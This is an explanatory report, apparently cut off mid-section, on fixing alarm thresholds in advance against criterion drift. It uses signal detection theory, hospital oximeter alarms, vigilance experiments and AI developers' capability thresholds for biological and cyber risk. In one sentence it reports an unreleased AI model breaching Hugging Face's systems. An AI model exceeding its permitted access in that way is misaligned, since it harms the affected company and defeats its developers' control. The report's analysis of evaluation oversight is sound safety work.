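# Alarm thresholds fixed in advance as a defence against criterion drift

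## What an alarm threshold is and what it means to fix one in advance

An alarm threshold is a written rule for how much evidence of danger is enough to raise an alarm. Hospitals use such rules to decide when a monitor should alert a nurse, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to decide when a new model needs stronger protection against misuse. Fixing a threshold in advance means choosing it before the cases arrive and then making it hard to change. This is done because, after a long run of harmless alarms, the people keeping watch may start to want stronger evidence before they act on the next one, even though the danger is as great as before.

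A simple example is the pulse oximeter, a bedside monitor with a sensor, usually on the fingertip, that measures how much of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity is in use. Readings in the middle or high nineties look normal, and many hospitals set the alarm to sound when the reading falls below 90%. Curry and Jungquist (2014), in *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue*, find that limit sensible in operating rooms and intensive care, where a breathing tube can slip and a specialist is there to act. When hospitals brought the devices to general wards, the same limit set off a very large number of alarms, because patients moved and disturbed the sensor, and many stopped breathing briefly in their sleep and recovered unaided.

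AI developers have written similar rules for a danger that is much harder to observe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models the company plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass those filters, and tighter security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold, labelled "High", for models that give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model.

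An AI developer cannot check directly for a catastrophe that has not happened, the way a nurse can usually walk to the bed and see whether the patient is in trouble. OpenAI says that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

### Evidence, criterion and the four outcomes

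Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to describe decisions of this sort. It grew out of research on how people perceive faint stimuli, and researchers later applied it in other fields, such as the study of memory. In its simplest form, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe it in *Beyond detection rate*, an observer must decide whether a signal is present using only the strength of the evidence.

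The evidence varies even when the danger does not. A plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs when no danger is present forms a hill, with most cases near the middle and a few far out on either side. Cases with danger form another hill, further towards strong evidence, and the two overlap. On an oximeter, a lower reading is stronger evidence of danger, and the overlap is large. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, an article on breathing problems after surgery, cites work by Sun and colleagues in which 37% of patients had readings of 90% or less. Many of them were in no acute danger. Conversely, according to Curry and Jungquist, a patient with a serious infection can keep a reassuring reading for a long time because faster breathing holds it up.

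The criterion is the point on the scale at which the observer starts to raise the alarm. Every case then has one of four outcomes. A hit is an alarm when danger is present, and a miss is no alarm when danger is present. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no danger, and a correct rejection is no alarm when there is no danger. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and drives if it looks like rain but cycles if it does not. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling into a downpour is a miss. Both errors have harmful consequences, though seldom the same ones.

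Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the evidence separates danger from safety, which is separate from where the criterion lies. It is the distance between the centres of the two hills, divided by their spread. In an invented example, evidence scores average 0 without danger and 2 with danger, each set following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. In the last row of the table, a better instrument cuts the standard deviation by a third, which raises d′ to 3.

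| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Misses, as a share of dangerous cases | False alarms, as a share of safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7% | 7% |

If the evidence stays the same, moving the criterion can reduce misses only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. Better evidence reduces both. Researchers can calculate an observer's sensitivity, d′, from behaviour using the method described in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. They convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into distances in standard deviations and subtract the second from the first. With the criterion at 1.0, a hit rate of 84% becomes 1 and a false-alarm rate of 16% becomes −1, which gives a d′ of 2. With the criterion at 1.5, the figures are 0.5 and −1.5, and d′ is still 2 because the observer has become more reluctant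 to raise the alarm but no worse at telling danger from safety.

Hospitals face the same trade-off when they set alarm limits on monitors. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% can cut alarms by 75%, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study in a Kenyan neonatal unit. But more extreme limits also delay the alarm. Curry and Jungquist describe wards where monitors stay silent until the heart rate passes 130 or drops below 50 beats a minute. Such limits give few false alarms, but a nurse may not notice a problem until the alarm sounds, when the patient may already need emergency treatment. They conclude that no oximeter limit gives early warning for patients whose lungs are failing from, for example, infection or a clot. For these patients, they suggest trying to raise sensitivity by adding a monitor that measures how much air the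 patient breathes, though nobody had tested the combination in an outcome trial when they wrote.

### Threshold and criterion can part company

In this report, a threshold is an alarm level that someone has written down as a rule or entered into a machine, while a criterion is the level of evidence at which a person or group in fact raises the alarm. For example, a ward's monitors might sound when a patient's oxygen saturation falls to 90%, but its nurses might have learned to finish what they are doing unless it drops into the low eighties. The criterion is then somewhere in the low eighties, even though nobody has changed the threshold of 90%. The pressure on nurses to respond later in this way is strong. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* cites studies in which 85–99% of alarms needed no immediate action, and others that link exposure to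 such alarms with slower responses.

In AI development the gap is easier to overlook, because the threshold names an ability and somebody still has to judge from test results whether a model has it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That is a low criterion, since the lack of a reassuring result was enough to trigger action. A company could leave the wording of its threshold unchanged but begin to require positive proof that novices benefit. Its criterion would then be much higher, and outsiders could not detect the change by reading the threshold.

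Judging whether a threshold has been crossed can be difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A written rule constrains the criterion less as decisions come to depend more on such assessments.

### Why alarms become rarer

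Suppose a hospital or company notices fewer alarms than it used to. There may be less danger. The evidence may have improved, so that fewer harmless cases look alarming. Or the criterion may have moved, so that the people watching no longer report cases they once would have. These explanations call for very different responses, and the number of alarms is a poor guide to which one is true.

The invented example has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous, and starts with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1.0.

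| What changes | Dangerous cases | Hits | Misses | False alarms | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,655 |
| Danger halves | 50 | 42 | 8 | 1,579 | 1,621 |
| Evidence improves (d′ = 3) | 100 | 93 | 7 | 661 | 754 |
| Criterion rises to 1.5 | 100 | 69 | 31 | 661 | 730 |

When danger is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so even halving the danger barely changes the total number of alarms. Better evidence and a higher criterion each cut the alarms by more than half, and an alarm log would look almost the same in both cases. The number of misses differs greatly, with 7 under better evidence and 31 under a higher criterion. But misses are what an organisation is least likely to have counted, and when danger is rare, it may wait years for enough of them to compare.

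Skinner and Giesbrecht discuss a related problem in laboratory research, where people who watch for rare targets detect fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists have often attributed this decline to failing attention, but observers may also have raised their criterion while their attention held steady. False alarms help distinguish these explanations, because they increase when sensitivity declines and decrease when the criterion rises. This check fails if observers gave almost no false alarms to begin with, because the number can then barely fall. Many standard laboratory tasks have this defect.

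Some movements of the criterion are justified. If experience shows that a certain pattern is harmless, or that the danger has become less frequent, a sensible watcher will ask for stronger evidence than before. Curry and Jungquist report excellent outcomes at one hospital that required stronger evidence of danger by lowering its oximeter limit on general wards from 90% to 80%. From here on, criterion drift means only the part of the movement that accumulated experience causes but that does not follow from what the experience shows about the danger.

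Suppose a danger turns up on average once in a thousand shifts. The chance that a hundred shifts in a row pass without it is about 90%. If the danger were half as frequent, the chance would be about 95%. A hundred quiet shifts are therefore almost equally likely in both cases and give hardly any reason to think the danger has halved. A watcher who becomes much harder to alarm after such a run has drifted, even if the change feels reasonable to them.

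### The parts of the defence

Fixing a threshold in advance as a defence against drift means calculating its level beforehand, defining the response to crossing it, and making a binding commitment not to change it later. Many real thresholds meet only one or two of these conditions.

The level should be based on a threat model and on how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. A threat model is a stated account of how the harm would happen and what would be observable along the way. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each area of danger it tracks and derives its capability thresholds from it. It tracks an area only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm and build tests whose results closely follow the relevant ability.

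According to *Patterns of unexpected in-hospital deaths*, the originators of the 90% oxygen limit, by contrast, chose it arbitrarily in the early 1980s, largely because it was a round number, and the physiological argument for it came afterwards. A limit can be precise and very widely used even if nobody derived it. AI thresholds tend to have a reasoned threat model but no precise measurement. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

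A defined response specifies what happens when the alarm is raised and who must act. Without one, people must decide afresh each time whether the alarm matters, and a drifted criterion can affect that decision. The oximeter works well in an operating room partly because an anaesthetist is already there to respond. On a general ward, signals from many patients arrive together at a central nursing station, and Curry and Jungquist write that the clamour led many to abandon the systems. OpenAI ties a response to each level of danger. At "High" it requires safeguards before release, and at the more severe "Critical" it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

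Binding a threshold means making it hard or slow to change or ignore. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This requirement makes changes visible but does not make them rare. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and calls the policy a living document. The May 2026 version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic said was "to better track the threat model of concern".

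OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had determined that a forthcoming model might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rewrite at such a time may correct a rule that events have shown to be poor, or relax one that has become inconvenient. Binding thresholds slow both kinds of change, so the main objection to fixing them in advance is that doing so also hinders corrections based on experience.

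## How uneventful experience moves the criterion

Psychologists can move a person's criterion in the laboratory by changing how often targets appear, which they call prevalence. When targets become rare, people usually want stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss a larger share of them. In some experiments, though, rarity has had the opposite effect, and people have started to report things they would earlier have let pass. Which effect occurs depends largely on whether people find out when they are wrong.

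### Missing what is rare

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, people searched simulated X-ray images of airport baggage for guns and knives. Half of the bags held a weapon in one condition, and 2% did in the other. According to *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people missed weapons considerably more often at the lower rate, mainly because their criterion was higher.

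Many later experiments have given the same result. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in about half of the trials to one with targets in far fewer, most often 2–5%. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues think unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding.

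Professional experience does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the usual rate of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women.

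People who often find targets can still miss a kind that hardly ever appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied players of a smartphone game who inspect luggage for forbidden items. The data covered more than 20 million searches, and half of the bags contained something to find. Players spotted items that appeared in more than 1% of bags 92% of the time, but found 30 very rare items only 27% of the time, Medical Xpress (2013) reported. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap, since players had little chance to learn what the rare items looked like. Even so, dealing with ordinary incidents every week may not keep an organisation alert to an extraordinary one.

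### What a watcher can keep track of

People making yes-or-no decisions can roughly track how often they say yes and, if they are told the right answers, how often they are wrong. Lyu and colleagues argue that when targets become rare, these two kinds of information shift the criterion in opposite directions.

The invented example from earlier, with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1.0, shows why. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases are dangerous. The watcher raises 500 alarms, of which 79 are false, and misses 79 dangerous cases. Now suppose only 20 are dangerous and the criterion stays where it is. The watcher raises 172 alarms, of which 155 are false, and misses 3 dangerous cases.

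A watcher who learns the truth about each case will notice that nearly all the errors are now false alarms. The obvious correction is to require stronger evidence. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest that people try to keep the two kinds of error equally frequent. In the example, this would mean raising the criterion to 2.25, which gives 12 false alarms and 12 misses. Those 12 misses would be 60% of the dangerous cases.

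A watcher who never learns which judgements were correct notices only that the alarms have fallen from 500 to 172. The drop could mean that there is less danger or that the watcher has become too reluctant to raise the alarm. A watcher who suspects reluctance will lower the criterion and start to report doubtful cases. Lyu and colleagues think people probably make such corrections without being aware of them.

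Neither correction changes the evidence, so d′ should stay about the same, and in the experiments it mostly does. Lyu and colleagues found small declines in some conditions, such as from 2.59 to 2.33, and suggest that people were answering faster and therefore less accurately.

Schwark and colleagues tested the error-counting explanation by falsely telling participants that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses. The participants became readier to report a target and found more of them, though they also gave more false alarms. The feedback changed only what they believed about their own mistakes, since the targets stayed the same.

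### When rarity widens the category

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) brought the opposite shift to wide attention. In its first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots drawn from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% kept the same standard.

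Levari and colleagues called this widening "prevalence-induced concept change" and found it in more serious judgements too. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless. In another study, participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

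The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told participants beforehand that blue dots would become less common, when they asked participants to give the same dot the same answer throughout, and when they added a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The bonus helped somewhat. On the statistical measure that Levari and colleagues used, the shift was about 22 with no special instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the bonus. Simply asking watchers to keep their standard steady therefore looks like a weak defence, even when they know the danger is becoming rarer.

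None of these participants learned whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues suspected that this was why the results differed so much from those of the baggage studies. They analysed data from 51 people, each of whom judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both series, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning after the first 200. Participants became less willing to call a dot blue when they received feedback and more willing when they did not.

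A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results with one exception. People who had first done the series with feedback did not widen the category in the later series without it. They seem to have kept the strict criterion they had just learned, even after the feedback stopped.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that feedback has a consistent influence, but that the widening does not always appear without it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to find a letter T among Ls when it was present in 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets at the lower rate. Without it, another 98 showed no reliable change in misses but gave more false alarms at the lower rate, as the widening would predict.

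Results are less consistent in tasks closer to real work. Caruso and colleagues describe recent studies in which people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. Participants who received feedback became stricter at low prevalence. Those who received none did not become stricter, but they did not reliably broaden what they counted as a target either. In the blood-cell study, this was true of both experts and novices. Across all the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial increased the upward shift in the criterion by about one standard deviation.

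Learning how often each category appears does not seem enough to produce the widening. According to *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change: Universal or Context-Dependent?*, a standard AI model for learning from sequences did the opposite, favouring whichever category had become more common. People may also rely on something else, such as an expectation of how many targets there should be.

Criterion drift can therefore make people either complacent or too easily alarmed. A fixed threshold could in principle guard against both, by stopping people from dismissing evidence they would once have acted on and from treating ever weaker signs as danger.

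### Whether the criterion really moves

Balakrishnan argued in 1998 that data from vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare signals over a long period, do not show a shifted criterion. Nearly all the evidence for a shift came from estimates of beta, a measure of bias that relies on the technical assumptions of signal detection theory. Balakrishnan used a method that does not need those assumptions and found no bias towards either answer, even when signals were rare and the watch was long.

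Researchers usually assume that the scores of safe and dangerous cases are equally spread out. Suppose instead that, in the invented example, the scores of dangerous cases spread one and a half times as widely as those of safe cases. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 1.67 with the criterion at 1.0 and 2 with the criterion at 2.0, although the evidence is identical. If the assumption is wrong, researchers could therefore mistake a moved criterion for a change in sensitivity, or the reverse.

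Balakrishnan offered two other explanations of why people report fewer signals when signals are rare. Rarity might change how much the evidence varies, or how people decide when to stop gathering it. Later work on visual search supports a version of the second explanation, together with a moving criterion. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people both changed how much evidence they required and gave up sooner on displays without a target. A model in which only the criterion moved could not account for the results.

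Some misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target was there but had already pressed the wrong key, and that they could catch the mistake when allowed to correct their last answer. Lyu and colleagues reply that slips have not held up as a general explanation. In their experiments, slips should have been equally common whenever targets were rare, but people missed the most obvious targets mainly during or after a series with feedback.

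The dispute over long watches is harder to settle because people give so few false alarms during them. Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task in which people see a stream of images, most lasting 0.8 seconds, and report the occasional one that lasts 1.12 seconds. Performance falls within three minutes, so researchers could repeat the test many times in one session. They would first have to make false alarms more common, for instance by changing the instructions or the rewards.

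The dot experiments avoid much of the difficulty because they do not depend on beta. The same person gave different answers to the same colours, and the change reversed direction with feedback. This is good evidence that rarity can change how readily people say yes, though it does not prove that the criterion rises during a long watch, which is a different task.

People may also stop looking sooner, and a rule about how much evidence should trigger an alarm does not ensure that they gather the evidence. If an AI developer keeps its threshold but runs shorter tests after several reassuring results, it may miss a danger that the old tests would have found. The rule would have to set the amount of testing in advance as well.

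### When nothing has ever gone wrong

Participants in an experiment with feedback learn about both their misses and their false alarms. People guarding against a catastrophe that has never happened get no such reliable feedback, and in this respect they are like Levari's participants, who widened the category. But they do see what follows each decision, and so far it has always been another quiet day. The quiet makes any alarm they raised seem false and any decision not to raise one seem right, and only a disaster would teach them the opposite.

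The criterion therefore seems more likely to drift toward complacency wherever people treat a lack of incidents as proof that they judged correctly. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, repeated confirmation of correct "no" answers strengthens the habit of saying no. Uneventful days could provide the same confirmation, whether or not the answers were correct.

Uneventful outcomes are often poor evidence of whether an alarm was justified. If people respond to an alarm by taking precautions, the absence of harm afterwards may mean that the precautions worked. In 2025, some companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. They cannot tell from an absence of attacks whether the safeguards were unnecessary. Missed dangers may also stay hidden. Wolfe points out that a patient with a missed cancer may walk out of the clinic, so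 researchers studying the readers never learn of the error. A false alarm is more likely to come to light because somebody follows it up.

Over-alarm seems more likely where people judge their vigilance by how much they find and nobody can show that a finding was wrong. An ethics board comes close to meeting both conditions. It may receive better proposals every year and still reject as many, because its members have started to object to things they used to accept.

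These predictions go beyond the experiments. Lyu and colleagues did not test delayed or incomplete feedback, but wrote that it would be interesting to do so. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect when people received only a summary after a block of trials, but that result came from six comparisons in a single publication. It remains unclear how strongly a vague and occasional signal, such as the absence of disaster, moves the criterion.

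### How much a quiet run should count

A short calculation shows how much of the movement that quiet experience causes is justified. Suppose that a watcher does not know whether a danger is real. If it is not, every exposure to it will be quiet. If it is, each exposure has some chance *r* of revealing it, and the chance that *n* independent exposures all stay quiet is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

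odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a watcher who initially gives the danger a 10% chance of being real and then has 100 quiet exposures.

| Chance that one exposure reveals a real danger | Odds multiplied by | Probability of danger after 100 quiet exposures | Quiet exposures needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.006 | 0.07% | 14 |
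| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 3.9% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 9.1% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 9.9% | 6,932 |

If a danger would show itself in 1 of 20 exposures, 100 quiet exposures almost certainly rule it out. If it would show itself in only 1 of 1,000, as in the earlier example of a hundred quiet shifts, the watcher learns very little from the same number. Both runs feel the same to the people who live through them, so experience is an unreliable guide to whether the danger is present.

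The right size of the shift can also be calculated. In the invented example with a d′ of 2, each half-point rise in the score multiplies the odds of danger by 2.7. If the costs of the two errors have not changed, a watcher should raise the criterion from 1.0 to 1.5 only once quiet experience has cut the odds by the same factor. This takes about 20 quiet exposures if the danger shows itself in 1 of 20, but about 1,000 if it shows itself in 1 of 1,000. In the second case, 100 quiet exposures justify a criterion of only 1.05, so if the watcher has moved to 1.5, nearly all of the change is drift.

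The calculation requires an estimate of *r*. Because the danger has never appeared, this estimate has to come from a threat model rather than from experience. A watcher without a threat model may be tempted to assume that a real danger would have appeared by now.

Exposures also count as evidence only if the danger could have appeared in them. If the danger comes from an ability that only a stronger AI system would have, the weaker systems would have been harmless whether or not the stronger one is dangerous, so *r* is zero and the odds are multiplied by 1, however many quiet years go by. If the ability develops gradually, experience with the weaker systems may provide some evidence, but less than the number of quiet years suggests.

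### From single observers to organisations

Almost all of this evidence comes from people making hundreds of quick decisions in one sitting, so it should apply most directly to people who do similar work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners also became stricter with feedback and showed no shift without it.

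Adding a second person may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including having two people search together, and only one raised the detection of rare targets. That change inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. More recently, scattering occasional trials with known targets through the search, each followed by feedback, also reduced the low-prevalence effect. Organisations can do something similar by planting test cases, which let people discover their misses when real misses are too rare or too well hidden for people to learn from them.

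Unlike a laboratory participant, a safety committee may decide only a few times a year, after discussion and with a written record. Caruso and colleagues suspect that immediate feedback matters because people learn the bias implicitly, through repetition. If so, a committee has little opportunity to learn it this way. Committees can still drift for other reasons, as NASA's managers did when they grew used to damaged seals before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But the size of a shift in a dot-judging experiment does not show how far a committee will drift.

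A committee cannot assume that telling staff a danger remains serious will undo what they have learned from daily work, or have the same effect as encountering the danger. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that expectations about how common a target is affect a search differently if people form them from experience rather than from instructions.

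Committees also depend on individuals who watch more closely, such as the nurse who hears the monitors or the engineer who reads an AI model's test results, to decide which cases to pass on. If these individuals' criterion has risen, fewer doubtful cases will reach the committee, and it may apply its own threshold faithfully without seeing the evidence that would have crossed it.

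## Calculating a threshold from a threat model and the costs of error

Nobody can read the alarm level for an unprecedented danger off past experience. It has to come from a threat model and a judgement of how bad each kind of mistake would be. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Trace the pathway that leads to it.
3. Choose an observable step on the pathway that comes early enough to act on.
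4. Estimate how strong the evidence at that step would be with and without danger.
5. Put a price on a miss and on a false alarm.
6. Compute the level of evidence at which raising the alarm becomes the cheaper choice.
7. Add a margin for measurement error and for the time a response takes.

Nuclear engineers quantify most of these steps. AI developers have mainly described them in words, which leaves more room for argument about whether a model has reached the threshold.

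### From a harm to something observable

The harm has to be specific enough to trace how it would happen. "Misuse of AI" is too broad, but "a novice makes and releases a biological weapon with an AI model's advice" specifies an actor, a tool and an outcome. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide the route to a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, so that no one person can steer the overall estimate.

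The next choice is which step on the route to monitor. An early step leaves more time to respond, but many harmless cases reach it too. For example, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that an AI model could answer exam questions about biological weapons correctly and still be far from able to guide an amateur through making one. A late step, such as the discovery of a finished weapon, is much stronger evidence but leaves almost no time to respond.

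Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and asks what minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes this method in a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

A threshold protects only against routes to harm that somebody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to list every route for a technology with as many uses as AI, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

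Once analysts have chosen the step, they need to know what scores safe and dangerous cases each produce there. A hospital can estimate both from the records of patients who did and did not deteriorate. An AI developer has many results from models that caused no catastrophe, but none from a model that did.

### Pricing the errors

The cost of a miss is an average over its possible consequences. In the commuting example from *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, half of the rainy days bring light rain, which reduces a cyclist's enjoyment by 10 points, and half bring heavy rain, which reduces it by 90. The average cost of cycling into rain is therefore 50 points. When a miss can lead to catastrophe, the average can depend almost entirely on the worst outcome. If 99 misses in 100 did no damage and the other did 50,000 units, the average would be 500, but someone who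 had seen only a few misses would probably estimate it as zero.

Some regulators give large accidents extra weight. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times as unlikely. A developer who did the same would treat a miss as worse than its expected damage alone suggests.

The harm from a false alarm also goes beyond the time spent investigating it. An AI developer may add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and people may go without a useful product for months. Maritime regulators faced a similar problem when they asked how much benefit would justify a given risk of death. They borrowed a ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

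The calculation requires only the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, not a dollar value for either. An analyst can therefore set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and ask how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence points to danger. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if danger is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if danger is absent. A ratio of 5 means the evidence is five times as likely when danger is present as when it is absent, and a ratio of 1 means it is equally likely either way.

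The cheapest policy is to raise the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a value called β (beta):

β = [P(no danger) / P(danger)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The probabilities are those that apply before anyone looks at the evidence. Here β is the value that a watcher ought to use, though psychologists also estimate it from people's behaviour as a measure of bias.

The rule follows from comparing the expected costs of staying silent and raising the alarm. The expected cost of staying silent is the cost of a miss multiplied by the probability of danger given the evidence. The expected cost of raising the alarm is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the probability of safety given the evidence. The alarm is worth raising when the first product is larger, and Bayes' rule turns that comparison into the formula. An appendix to a report by the US National Academies reaches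 the same cutoff by minimising the total cost of both errors. At that cutoff, a small move in either direction would increase the cost from one kind of error by as much as it reduced the cost from the other.

This version assumes that correct decisions have no cost. If they do have a cost, the cost of each error is replaced by its extra cost over the correct decision. For a miss, this is the cost of missing a danger minus the cost of catching it. The change matters when an alarm can reduce the harm but not prevent it.

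The rule can also be stated as a probability. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger, given the evidence, is above 1 in 501. By the same reasoning, an existing threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, discuss a radiologist who might act when the probability of breast cancer reaches 5%, or at a more lenient 2%. The 5% threshold makes sense if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold if it is 49 times as bad. In their illustration, moving from 5% to 2% finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

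To turn β into a position on the evidence scale, an analyst needs the shapes of the two hills. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 without danger and on d′ with danger, the likelihood ratio at a score of *x* is e raised to the power (d′*x* − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for *x* gives:

threshold = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two distributions, where the evidence favours neither side. The second moves the threshold up when danger is rare and down when misses are serious. The likelihood-ratio rule holds for distributions of any shape, but this formula does not. If the distributions have different spreads or unusually long tails, the analyst has to compare their heights directly.

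### A worked example

Take the invented test from earlier, with a d′ of 2. Suppose that danger is present in 1% of cases and that a miss is 500 times as costly as a false alarm. Then:

β = (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 500) = 0.198

threshold = 2/2 + (ln 0.198)/2 = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

At this level, the watcher catches 96% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 42% of safe ones. The average cost per case is about 0.60 times the cost of one false alarm. The table compares this policy with three others.

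| Policy | Threshold | Misses, as a share of dangerous cases | False alarms, as a share of safe cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise the alarm | none | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Be right as often as possible | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 4.51 |
| Minimise cost | 0.19 | 4% | 42% | 0.60 |
| Always raise the alarm | none | 0% | 100% | 0.99 |

The second row uses the formula in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* for an observer who wants to give as many correct answers as possible, and so treats both errors as equally bad. This observer is right in 99% of cases but misses nine out of ten dangers. Accuracy is therefore a poor goal when guarding against a rare and serious harm.

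Since β is below 1, the alarm sometimes sounds on evidence that favours safety. A score of 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely from a safe case as from a dangerous one, but it is above the threshold. With the errors weighted this way, the watcher should raise the alarm unless the evidence is clearly reassuring. Some AI companies followed a policy of this kind in 2025, when they added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

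In 10,000 cases, the watcher would raise about 4,300 alarms, of which 96, or about one in 45, would be real. This ratio is likely to cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly after many alarms that needed no action. The formula doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumptions that every false alarm has the same cost and every hit gets a full response. If the staff stop responding, the calculated threshold is no longer the lowest-cost one.

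A lower threshold is less burdensome if it triggers a cheaper response. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds on the same scale and link each higher one to a stronger action. A score of 0.19 might lead only to a second test, and a higher score to an expensive intervention. The second test has to add new information, because repeating the first may reproduce its mistake.

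Better evidence helps more. If d′ rose to 3, the best threshold would catch 98% of dangerous cases with false alarms in 17% of safe ones, and the average cost would fall to 0.27. If d′ fell to 1, the cost would be 0.94, so running the test would be barely better than treating every case as dangerous.

### Margins for error and delay

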